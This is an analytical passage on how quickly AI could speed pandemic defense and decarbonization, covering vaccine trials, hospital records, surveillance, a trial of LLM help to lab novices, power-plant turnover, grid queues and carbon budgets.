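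AI may have saved more time in more routine work. Pfizer used it to clean trial data as they arrived, and closed the database 22 hours after the last entries instead of the usual three to six weeks. According to CEPI, AstraZeneca used forecasts of infections to choose trial sites. Similar tools could help write regulatory applications or find suitable volunteers. They would shorten several steps by days or weeks each, which would be valuable in a growing epidemic.

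A much larger gain would require AI that could predict whether a vaccine will protect people from a few early blood samples, or without any. CEPI judged in 2022 that the computing methods for this were fairly mature but held back by gaps in the understanding of immunity. Far more capable AI might close those gaps, as Amodei hopes. Regulators would still need evidence that the predictions were reliable, and the best evidence would come from vaccines that had already gone through ordinary trials. Health agencies could begin gathering it between pandemics, so the adoption lag depends partly on whether they start early.

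### Electronic records in American hospitals

American hospitals' adoption of electronic health records shows that a health system can take a long time to adopt a useful technology, and that money and law can speed it up considerably. Hospitals had been able to buy computer systems for decades, but in 2008 only 9 percent had even a basic electronic record, officially defined as including doctors' notes, medication lists and test results. Some of the others had partial systems.

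In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic health records if they met requirements called "meaningful use". From 2015 the act cut public insurance payments to those that did not take part. According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals*, hospitals received $21.8 billion and office-based practices $16.2 billion. The government also set up 62 regional centers to help with adoption.

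Hospital adoption of electronic records then rose quickly, from 16 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2012, 76 percent in 2014 and 98 percent in 2018, according to *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026). Adoption was slower among office-based doctors, rising from 17 percent in 2008 to 91 percent in 2024. An older series from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology jumps from 59 percent of hospitals in 2013 to 97 percent in 2014, but the office switched that year from counting basic records to counting certified ones.

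We can't tell exactly how much of the rise the HITECH Act caused, since other countries were also digitizing. *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* reports that adoption in South Korean hospitals rose from 15 percent in 2010 to 58 percent in 2015. German hospitals went from 40 percent in 2007 to 68 percent in 2017. Definitions of adoption differ, but the United States started as low as South Korea in 2010 and climbed faster. About $38 billion and the threat of lower payments probably shortened the process by several years, but it still took most of a decade even though the software already existed.

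Hospitals took longer to use electronic health records well than to buy them. Critics of the HITECH Act call it a "check the box" program, because hospitals could qualify by following set procedures whether or not patients benefited. The act did little to spread advanced uses such as data-driven decisions and the exchange of records between institutions. In *Electronic health record adoption in US hospitals* (2017), Adler-Milstein, Holmgren and colleagues describe a divide between hospitals that use their records in advanced ways and those that don't. This matters for pandemic defense because a health department trying to spot an outbreak needs data from many hospitals at once.

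AI should spread through hospitals faster than electronic records did, because the records are now in place and vendors can add AI features through updates, as Epic did with its sepsis model. But an update can't remove the incompatible systems, contracts and legal objections that can keep hospitals from sharing data.

### Surveillance, indoor air and protective equipment

Detection is the step where a small delay does the most harm, because early outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every D days, a delay of d days multiplies the number of cases by

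2^(d/D)

If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days later means that every later step of the response starts with four times as many cases.

The Secretariat found that outbreaks in 2025 exposed the same weaknesses as before, especially limited early detection and poor coordination. H5N1 bird flu infected American poultry, dairy cattle and occasionally people, which showed that monitoring of animal diseases remains patchy even in a rich country. Surveillance is weaker still in many poorer countries.

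AI can scan news reports, clinic records and genetic sequences far faster than people. BlueDot, a Canadian company that does this, alerted its clients to the Wuhan cluster on December 31, 2019, the same day as the official report. The alert saved little time because the software needed somebody to write about the cases first. To find a virus earlier, health services have to take samples from patients, animals or sewage, and laboratories have to sequence them. Governments must also be willing to report what they find, and the risk of closed borders gives them a reason to wait. WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

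Other defenses work before anyone knows what the pathogen is. Cleaner indoor air is one. In a room with well-mixed air, the steady concentration of an airborne virus is approximately

C = G / (V × a)

where G is the amount of virus that infected people breathe out per hour, V is the volume of the room, and a is the number of times per hour that clean air replaces the room's air. Raising a from 2 to 6 cuts the concentration by two thirds. Building owners can do this with more outdoor air or better filters, and ultraviolet lamps that inactivate viruses have a similar effect.

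None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, but people have to install and maintain equipment in a very large number of schools, offices and hospitals. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American professional society for heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings. It is voluntary unless governments write it into their building codes. AI could work out which rooms need the most attention or design cheaper lamps, but electricians would still have to install them.

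Protective equipment is easier to adopt because a government can buy it in advance. Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter air, protect against many airborne diseases from the first day of an outbreak if workers have them and know how to fit them. Factories need time to increase output, so a stockpile is much more useful than a plan to buy masks later. A few officials can decide to build a stockpile, so it is one of the few physical defenses that don't depend on mass adoption beforehand.

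### Defense needs many adopters and misuse needs few

Vaccines protect a population fully only when many people take them. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an epidemic stops growing once a share of about 1 − 1/R is immune. For R = 3, that share is two thirds, so about 83 percent of people have to take a vaccine that prevents 80 percent of infections. An attacker who used AI to help make a biological weapon would not need anyone else to adopt the technology.

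Misuse is also a matter of numbers. If n people try to cause an epidemic and each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 people each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a successful biological attack, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 9.5 percent. AI that doubled each person's chance would raise this to about 18 percent, even though nearly all of them would still fail. The risk of a pandemic could therefore rise even if health systems adopted AI faster than attackers on average, because one successful attack can be enough to start one.

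The asymmetry has limits. Attackers have to turn advice into practical skill, obtain materials and avoid being caught, and AI that knows a lot of biology may not help much with any of these. Some defenses need few adopters too. A handful of companies develop the most capable AI models and can make them refuse dangerous requests, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. These measures can be in place long before every hospital has changed its methods, although attackers could get around the screening by ordering from a single supplier that doesn't do it.

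The best public evidence on whether AI gives beginners practical skill is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without LLMs. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the main stages of producing a virus, and staff judged the results without knowing which group each person was in.

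On the main measure, success at all three core tasks, four people in the LLM group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded, which was not a statistically significant difference. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and its members tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLM help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Under their model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, a range that includes a modest harm, no effect and a large benefit.

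The trial was too small to settle whether LLMs help, because far fewer participants succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also covered only part of a real attempt, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The results therefore don't show that any participant could have produced a virus alone.

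Models have improved since the summer of 2025, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate may not describe the worst case for newer models or for tools built around them. An average over novices is also a poor guide to the rare person with more skill, more time and better equipment, who matters most when one success is enough to start a pandemic. The trial still gives some evidence that scores on written biology tests overstate how much AI helps people at a laboratory bench. This gap would slow attackers, but also the technicians who have to turn an AI-designed vaccine into doses.

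## Power plants, grids and the pace of decarbonization

Most of the world's carbon dioxide emissions come from equipment such as power stations, blast furnaces, cement kilns, cars and boilers. Better technology cuts emissions only when owners replace this equipment or use it less. A utility will usually keep a working coal plant unless closing it is profitable, much as mill owners kept their steam-driven factories.

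### How long equipment lasts

The equipment and structures in use at a given time make up the *capital stock*, and economists call its gradual replacement *turnover*. Suppose a country has 40 identical coal plants with 40-year lives. It opened one each year, so their ages are evenly spread, and from now on it replaces every plant that closes with a clean one. If owners close plants only at the end of their lives, the share still burning coal after t years is

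S(t) = (L − t) / L

where L is the lifetime. After 15 years, 25 of the 40 plants (62.5 percent) are still running. Now suppose the government makes every plant close at age 25. Fifteen plants close at once, another 15 reach the age limit over the next 15 years, and ten (25 percent) remain. Future emissions fall even further. Under the first rule the fleet goes on to emit about 20 years' worth of carbon dioxide at today's rate, and under the second about eight.

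Even if an AI system designed a better power plant tomorrow, existing plants would keep running unless the new one was cheap enough for owners to scrap them early. The pace of decarbonization therefore depends heavily on how long equipment lasts. Coal plants typically run for 40 to 50 years, according to *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression*. The table gives rough lifetimes for other equipment.

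| Equipment | Typical life |
|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 40 to 50 years |
| Gas power plants | About 40 years |
| Steelworks | About 40 years, with a costly relining of the blast furnace roughly every 20 |
| Cement kilns | About 40 years |
| Cars | About 15 years |
| Buildings | 50 to 100 years or more |

Cars are replaced more than twice as often as power plants. Buildings last longest, but their owners can replace a gas boiler or insulate a roof without demolishing the building. The owner of a blast furnace has a similar opportunity when it needs relining, because relining is expensive and the owner can compare its cost with that of a cleaner process. If the owner relines the furnace a year before a better process becomes available, the next natural chance to switch may be 20 years away.

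### Emissions that existing equipment will produce

*Committed emissions* are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its normal life. For power plants, researchers list every unit and add up

E = Σ (C × u × 8,760 × e × r)

Here C is a plant's capacity in megawatts, u is the average share of that capacity it uses, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, e is the carbon dioxide it emits per megawatt-hour, and r is the number of years it will keep running. A 1,000-megawatt coal plant that uses 53 percent of its capacity and emits 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour produces about 4.2 million tons a year. If it is 11 years old and runs until it is 40, it will emit about 120 million tons more.

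Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010) made the first widely cited estimate for the whole energy system in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*. They calculated that the equipment then in use would emit 496 billion tons of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, repeated the exercise with data on individual power plants worldwide, Chinese cement kilns and blast furnaces, and vehicle sales in 40 major countries and regions. Assuming lives of 40 years for power plants and industrial equipment and 15 years for cars, they estimated that the equipment in use at the end of 2018 would emit 658 billion tons, 54 percent of it from power plants and 25 percent from industry. Power plants proposed but not yet opened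 would add 188 billion tons, for a total of 846 billion.

Researchers compare these totals with the *remaining carbon budget*, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming below some limit. When Tong and colleagues wrote, the budget was 420 to 580 billion tons for 1.5 °C and 1,170 to 1,500 billion for 2 °C. Emissions from existing equipment alone would exceed the 1.5 °C budget. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave nearly identical totals of 660 and 850 billion tons. In the scenarios it used for comparison, emissions from all sources come to 510 billion tons if warming is held to about 1.5 °C and 890 billion if it stays below 2 °C.

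The budget has shrunk since then. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) estimates that 170 billion tons remain for 1.5 °C, about four years of emissions at the current rate. Coal plants alone would emit more than that if they ran for their usual lifetimes. In 2022 data, existing and new coal plants would emit 278 billion tons over those lifetimes, and they have emitted only about 10 billion tons a year since.

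Committed emissions are large because Asia's coal plants are young. Tong and colleagues attribute 41 percent of these emissions to China, where the average coal plant was 11 years old in 2018, compared with nearly 40 in the United States. A plant that was 11 years old in 2018 would not reach 40 until 2047.

Committed emissions are what existing fossil equipment would emit if nobody built any more and nobody closed any early. They are not a forecast, and Tong and colleagues stress that the total depends heavily on their assumptions. Closing existing power and industrial plants five years sooner would avoid roughly 70 to 100 billion tons, as would running them about nine percentage points below their usual share of capacity. Bell (2019), in *‘Committed’ CO2 emissions jeopardize international climate goals, UCI-led study finds*, reports that keeping to 1.5 °C would have meant retiring plants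 at about 25 years old, the age limit in the example above.

Early closure may also cost less than these totals suggest. Power plants and industrial equipment account for more than three quarters of committed emissions but less than a quarter of the value of all equipment that emits carbon dioxide, about $5 trillion out of $22 trillion. In the most promising cases, each dollar of equipment will go on to emit more than 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Scrapping it would therefore destroy less than $100 of equipment for each ton avoided, not counting the cost of replacing it.

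Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* counts 97.4 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2025, the second-highest figure on record, of which 78.1 gigawatts were in China. If these plants ran at typical rates for 40 years, they would emit about 16 billion tons of carbon dioxide. But the world's coal plants generated 0.6 percent less electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Operators increasingly keep coal plants as insurance against shortages, and a plant that stands idle most of the year emits far less than this estimate implies.

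### From a connection request to a working plant

Even a cheap solar farm can't replace a coal plant until it is connected to the grid, and in the United States its developer has to join a queue for a connection. The table shows the usual steps.

| Step | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer submits a design, proof that it controls the site, and a deposit | Paperwork |
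| System impact study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new plants added | Staff, data and computing |
| Facilities study | Engineers design any upgrades the grid needs and estimate their cost | Staff and site data |
| Agreement | The developer and the grid company sign a contract on cost and schedule | Money and negotiation |
| Grid upgrades | Crews install transformers, switches or new lines | Factories, land, permits and labor |
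| Plant construction | The developer builds the plant | Finance, permits, equipment and labor |

Grid operators now study most connection requests in groups, because several new plants may need the same upgrade. Suppose five projects split the cost of a $100 million upgrade equally, so each owes $20 million. If two withdraw, the other three owe about $33 million each, which may lead another to withdraw. Engineers have to redo part of the study each time projects withdraw.

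PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., has published timings for one such group. The group started with 306 projects, of which 216 were left for the second phase and 130 for the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The system impact studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or about 15 months in all. Projects in the next group applied between October 2020 and March 2021. By June 2026, the date of PJM's *Transition Cycle 2, Phase II System Impact Study Results FAQs for Developers*, they had waited more than five years for second-phase results, largely because of the backlog ahead of them and PJM's change to a new procedure.

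Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks grid connection queues across the United States, and the American Public Power Association summarizes its latest figures, published in July 2026. At the end of 2025, 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect, far more than the capacity of all existing American power plants. That was 10 percent less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts in 2025. The median project that signed a connection agreement that year had waited well over three years, and the median wait for commercial operation was more than five years. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn.

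These withdrawals overstate the loss of clean energy, because developers often file several requests to find out where connecting is cheap, then build only one project. It helps if weak projects leave early, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that they are leaving sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025. Projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5. Most of these had applied before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the grid, ordered reforms in 2023, so the full effect of the reforms will take several more years to appear.

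### What software has sped up

Connection studies are one of the best places to use AI in the systems that govern nuclear, pandemic and climate risk. They consist mostly of documents and simulations, and a mistake in a draft study does no physical harm if an engineer catches it. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, spent nearly two years studying a large group of requests by hand. Software from the company Pearl Street Technologies reproduced the study in ten days, with largely similar results, according to a federal commissioner quoted in pv magazine's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). The software automates standard engineering calculations, so the speedup did not require a breakthrough in AI.

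PJM is working with Google and Tapestry, a grid project at Google's parent company, on tools for the rest of the process. One of them, HyperQ, reads applications, some as long as 6,000 pages, and flags errors. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ does in minutes checks that normally take weeks. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* predicts that the tools will greatly shorten application processing. This is a forecast by the seller, whereas the MISO figure comes from comparing the software with a completed study.

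The Berkeley Lab figures give a rough limit on how much time such tools can save. If the median project waits a little over five years, with a little over three of those before the agreement, doing all the earlier work instantly would leave a wait of about two years. That would save far more time than faster design could have saved on the COVID-19 vaccines. The real saving would be smaller than this limit because developers would still have to raise money and negotiate, and faster studies would send more projects to the same equipment makers and construction crews at once.

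About 54 gigawatts of projects have completed PJM's studies and have signed or been offered an agreement. Their progress now depends on permits, supply chains and finance, which PJM doesn't control. Nationally, developers withdraw more than 40 percent of capacity even after signing an agreement.

AI can also help run the grid from hour to hour. In 2019 Google reported that machine learning had raised the value of its wind power by roughly 20 percent. The system predicted the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms 36 hours ahead, so Google could commit to deliveries in advance, which are worth more to a grid than unscheduled power. But Google compared the result with making no advance commitments, which overstates the system's benefit, and the figure doesn't measure any reduction in emissions.

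Software can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Wires heat up and sag as they carry more current, so they can carry more when cold air or wind cools them. Operators who measure and forecast these conditions can safely raise a line's limit for part of the day and put off building a new one. This kind of AI could spread quickly because it needs sensors and software but no new route across land.

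### Transformers, land and consent

A new power line or substation needs heavy equipment that few factories make. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting two to three years for cables and up to four for large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. These waits had almost doubled since 2021. Buyers of large gas turbines also faced waits of several years. Manufacturers can expand, but they are cautious because earlier booms left them with idle factories, and workers need years to learn to wind a large transformer by hand. AI might help design a transformer that is easier to make, but a utility would still have to test it before relying on it for 40 years.

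Securing land and consent often takes longer than obtaining equipment. The developers of SunZia, a power line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and began full construction in 2023. In between, they had to settle a route with federal agencies, landowners, the military and conservation groups. In a 2023 study of grids, the IEA estimated that new grid infrastructure usually takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, compared with 1 to 5 years for a wind or solar project.

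AI can help with some of the permitting for power lines. It can draft an environmental assessment in days, compare thousands of routes and pick one that crosses fewer farms. Opponents can also use it to write more and better objections. A legislature could shorten the process, for example by limiting how long courts may take over appeals, but that is a political choice about whose objections count.

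### Electricity for AI itself

AI also uses electricity. The IPCC warned in 2022 that growing demand for digital services could offset some of the emissions cuts from AI and other digital tools. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centers had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected their use to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Data centers account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world demand, but nearly half of the expected growth in the United States.

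The IEA expected emissions from data centers' electricity to grow from about 180 million tons a year to about 300 million by 2035, or up to 500 million if AI grew much faster. It estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 5 percent of the energy sector's total in 2035, several times what data centers would emit, but it saw no sign that such use was on its way. Companies are building data centers now, while the savings depend on thousands of factories, building managers and utilities changing how they work. AI could therefore add to emissions for some years even if it eventually cuts them.

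New demand also affects what gets built. Gas capacity in American grid queues grew by 86 percent in 2025, according to the Berkeley Lab figures, and reached 305 gigawatts by the middle of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi. Many of these plants will never open, but gas projects are more likely than solar or wind projects to be finished. A gas plant that opens in 2030 could run until 2070. Limited grid capacity also holds back data centers, and Texas paused data-center connections in 2026. A shortage of grid capacity can therefore delay both AI's growth and its help with the climate.

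### Solar, batteries and electric cars

The slow-turnover argument has a poor record on some of the most important technologies. In 2009 the IEA expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030. The world passed that in 2016 and added about 600 gigawatts in 2024 alone. Solar and wind supplied more than 17 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025). Battery packs cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010. More than one in five new cars sold in 2024 were electric, far more than most forecasters had expected a decade earlier.

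The IPCC offers an explanation. Solar panels, batteries and other small, modular products have become much cheaper as factories made more of them, while large one-off projects such as nuclear plants have had fewer chances to learn and have changed little in cost. A common formula for this is

cost = c₀ × (1 − w)^n

where c₀ is the starting cost, n is the number of times that total production has doubled, and w is the share by which cost falls with each doubling. For solar panels w has been about 20 percent, so ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90 percent. AI that improved factory design could raise w, and its benefits would reach every buyer of the next year's panels without any utility having to adopt AI.

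Cheap solar power is already displacing coal. Carbon Brief's *Coal power drops in China and India for first time* reports that coal power fell in both countries in 2025, for the first time in 52 years. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that power-sector emissions fell by 0.9 percent that year, although global emissions rose by 0.7 percent. Christine Shearer of Global Energy Monitor, quoted by Reccessary, calls the new coal plants the "tail end of an older investment wave", since investors committed to them before solar and wind undercut them.

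The decline in coal use may not last. In India, clean generation grew by 71 terawatt-hours in the period Carbon Brief examined, but electricity demand grew by an average of 85 terawatt-hours a year from 2019 to 2024. Unless clean generation grows by more than that average, coal use will rise again in a year of normal demand growth.

Whether cheap new power plants replace old ones early depends partly on interest rates. The owner of a coal plant has already paid for it, so a new solar farm has to cost less in total than the coal plant costs to run. For example, suppose a solar farm costs $800 per kilowatt, lasts 30 years and produces 20 percent of its maximum output on average. Repaying the loan adds about $48 to the cost of each megawatt-hour at 10 percent interest, but about $26 at 4 percent. If the coal plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run, it is worth replacing immediately at the lower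 rate but would stay open for years at the higher one. Governments can lower the interest rate with guarantees, without any new technology. Transformative AI could raise or lower rates, since a richer world would have more to lend but AI companies would compete to borrow it.

The example leaves out the cost of supplying power at night and in windless weeks. Batteries increasingly cover evening demand, but long gaps are harder to fill, which is one reason operators keep coal plants as backup. A plant that runs for only a few weeks a year emits little, so keeping it does limited harm to the climate.

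Electric cars made up only about 4 percent of the cars on the road in 2024, far less than their share of new sales. If every new car were electric from 2035 and cars lasted exactly 15 years, about half of the gasoline cars on the road at the start of 2035 would still be in use in mid-2042.

Even fast turnover would fall well short of the IEA's scenario for reaching net zero emissions by 2050, which requires cuts of 13.4 percent a year, according to Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026*. The largest fall this century was 5 percent, in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy. In the example of the 40 coal plants, closing each one at age 40 cuts emissions by an average of about 3 percent a year over 15 years, and closing each one at 25 cuts them by about 9 percent a year.

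## Warming that faster decarbonization cannot undo

Closing a coal plant early prevents future emissions but does not remove the carbon dioxide the plant has already emitted, some of which will stay in the air for thousands of years.

### Why delay adds up

The warming that carbon dioxide causes is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted:

ΔT = κ × E

Here ΔT is the warming, E is total CO₂ emissions since the nineteenth century, and κ is the warming per ton. The IPCC's best estimate of κ, from 2021, is 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tons, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The IPCC counted about 2,390 billion tons from 1850 through 2019, and people have emitted roughly 250 billion since, so the formula gives about 1.2 °C of warming so far. The latest annual update, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), puts all human-caused warming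 at 1.37 °C in 2025. Most of the difference is the net effect of other pollutants, some of which warm the planet while others cool it.

Warming rises nearly in a straight line with cumulative carbon dioxide emissions because several effects roughly cancel. Each additional ton of carbon dioxide traps a little less heat than the one before. But as emissions mount, forests and oceans absorb a smaller share of them, and the oceans also take up heat less readily.

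Since only total emissions matter, a late start adds warming. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tons a year, close to the actual figure, and then cuts emissions to zero in a straight line over 30 years. Starting the same decline 15 years later adds 15 × 40 = 600 billion tons, or about 0.27 °C of warming. The table also shows what happens if AI becomes available in year 15 and doubles the speed of the decline from then on.

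| Start of the decline | Years from start to zero | Further emissions (billion tons) | Further warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 | 600 | 0.27 °C |
| In 15 years | 30 | 1,200 | 0.54 °C |
| In 15 years, at double speed | 15 | 900 | 0.41 °C |
| Now, at double speed from year 15 | 22.5 | 525 | 0.24 °C |

Waiting 15 years for the AI leads to 50% more total emissions than starting cuts now without it. To make up for the delay, emissions would have to fall to zero immediately in year 15. The AI also helps after an early start, but it reduces emissions by less because there are fewer left to cut.

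### How much carbon is left

Forster and colleagues use the formula to calculate a remaining carbon budget. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and they expect another 0.10 °C from pollutants other than carbon dioxide, which leaves 0.16 °C before 1.5 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide, that is about 360 billion tons, counted from the middle of the decade. Subtracting the 213 billion tons emitted from then to the end of 2025, and 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, leaves roughly the 130 billion tons they report for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or about three years of emissions from the start of 2026. For an 83 percent chance, the budget was only 30 billion tons, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026).

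The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published in November, gives 150 billion tons. The two estimates differ by about half a year of emissions, which is small beside the other uncertainties. The budget could be around 200 billion tons larger or smaller depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants. A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project had put the budgets from January 2026 at 525 billion tons for 1.7 °C and 1,055 billion for 2 °C. In the table above, the decline that starts now would therefore exceed the 1.7 °C budget but stay within the 2 °C budget, while the same decline starting 15 years later would exceed both.

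Emissions have not begun a lasting decline. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected fall of 0.4 percent in fossil emissions this year, mostly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. Fires and forest damage in southeast Asia are still expected to push total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tons. Growth has slowed, though, from 1.7 percent a year in the decade before 2016 to 0.3 percent since.

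### What happens to temperature when emissions stop

People often speak of warming "in the pipeline", meaning warming that would arrive even if everyone stopped emitting. This usage confuses two thought experiments. In the older one, the *concentration* of carbon dioxide in the air stays at today's level. The planet then keeps warming for centuries as the oceans slowly absorb heat, and in 2007 the IPCC estimated the initial pace at about 0.1 °C per decade. But a constant concentration requires continued emissions, because forests and oceans would otherwise draw the level down. In the newer experiment, net *emissions* fall to zero, and the temperature change that follows is called the zero emissions commitment.

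*Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) compared 18 climate models to estimate how much global temperature would change after carbon dioxide emissions stop. In the main experiment, each model simulated emissions of about 3,700 billion tons of carbon dioxide, followed by an abrupt stop. Fifty years later, the average temperature change was −0.07 °C, and individual models ranged from −0.36 to +0.29 °C. The IPCC adopted a central value of zero for this change.

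After carbon dioxide emissions stop, two slow processes have nearly equal and opposite effects on surface temperature. While carbon dioxide is rising, the oceans absorb heat and keep the surface cooler than it would otherwise be. Once emissions stop, they absorb less and less heat, so the surface warms. Forests and oceans also keep removing carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the surface. *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026), a preprint based on ten models, puts each effect at about 0.2 °C after 50 years.

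Warming should roughly stop soon after net carbon dioxide emissions do, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will speed up decarbonization. But an error of only 0.1 °C in the zero emissions commitment, the temperature change after emissions reach net zero, is equivalent to about 220 billion tons of carbon dioxide, more than the whole remaining budget for 1.5 °C. The commitment may also be larger in a hotter world. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results in which it stays close to zero up to about 2 °C of warming, but above that most models show continued warming after emissions stop. If so, a long delay would add warming before net zero and make it less likely that net zero ends the warming.

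### Seas and ice keep changing

Sea level will keep rising after surface temperature stabilizes, because the deep ocean takes centuries to millennia to adjust to a warmer surface and water expands as it warms. The IPCC expects the oceans to take up two to four times as much heat over the rest of this century as they did from 1971 to 2018, even if emissions fall quickly. Glaciers will keep shrinking for decades or centuries, and the Greenland ice sheet will almost certainly lose ice throughout the century.

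Sea level has risen by about 23 centimeters since 1901, and Forster and colleagues find that the rate has more than doubled, from 1.7 millimeters a year in 1976–1995 to 3.8 since 2018. The IPCC estimated that emissions up to 2016 alone had committed the world to a rise of 0.7 to 1.1 meters by 2300. It expects a rise of about 2 to 3 meters over 2,000 years if warming peaks at 1.5 °C, and 2 to 6 meters if it peaks at 2 °C, though it has low confidence in projections that far ahead.

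Matthias Mengel and colleagues calculated in 2018 that each five-year delay in the peak of emissions adds about 20 centimeters to sea level in 2300. If that rate held for longer delays, a 15-year delay would add about 60 centimeters. AI could improve forecasts of local flooding and help engineers design sea walls, but it can't make the deep ocean lose heat faster.

### Cleaner air and methane

Burning coal and heavy oil also releases sulfur dioxide, which forms tiny particles (aerosols) that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. The IPCC estimated that aerosols offset between 0 and 0.8 °C of warming in the 2010s. Rain washes these particles out within days or weeks, while the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. Closing a coal plant therefore ends its cooling effect almost at once, but the benefit of the avoided carbon dioxide builds up only over the following years.

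Aerosol pollution hides some of the warming caused by greenhouse gases, and this effect is already weakening. Forster and colleagues attribute most of the acceleration in human-caused warming since the 2000s to falling aerosol pollution. A better understanding of aerosols since the IPCC's 2021 report has also cut estimates of the remaining carbon budgets by around 100 billion tons. A rapid AI-driven exit from coal would cause some of the hidden warming to appear sooner. This is a poor reason to keep coal plants running, because their pollution kills people and their carbon dioxide would keep accumulating.

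Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, ton for ton, but most of it breaks down within about a decade, so cutting methane emissions can lower temperatures within years. Published carbon budgets already include a cut in methane emissions of about half between 2020 and 2050. Finding methane leaks in satellite images is one of the quicker ways for AI to help, because an operator can fix a leaking valve without replacing a power plant.

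### Tipping points and overshoot

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if warming stops. The table gives best estimates for some of the main cases, with ranges in brackets, from a 2022 review of the evidence by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

| System | Warming that could trigger the change | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|
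| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1–2) | About 10 years |
| Abrupt thaw of northern permafrost | 1.5 °C (1–2.3) | About 200 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | About 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | About 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| Amazon rainforest dieback | 3.5 °C (2–6) | About 100 years |
| Collapse of the main Atlantic current system | 4 °C (1.4–8) | About 50 years |

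Warming of 1.37 °C is already within the ranges for the first four systems, but the ranges are so wide that nobody can say which thresholds the world has crossed. Scientists can't yet say with much confidence how much each extra tenth of a degree raises the chance of crossing another threshold, so the harm from delay is harder to calculate than the simple formula implies.

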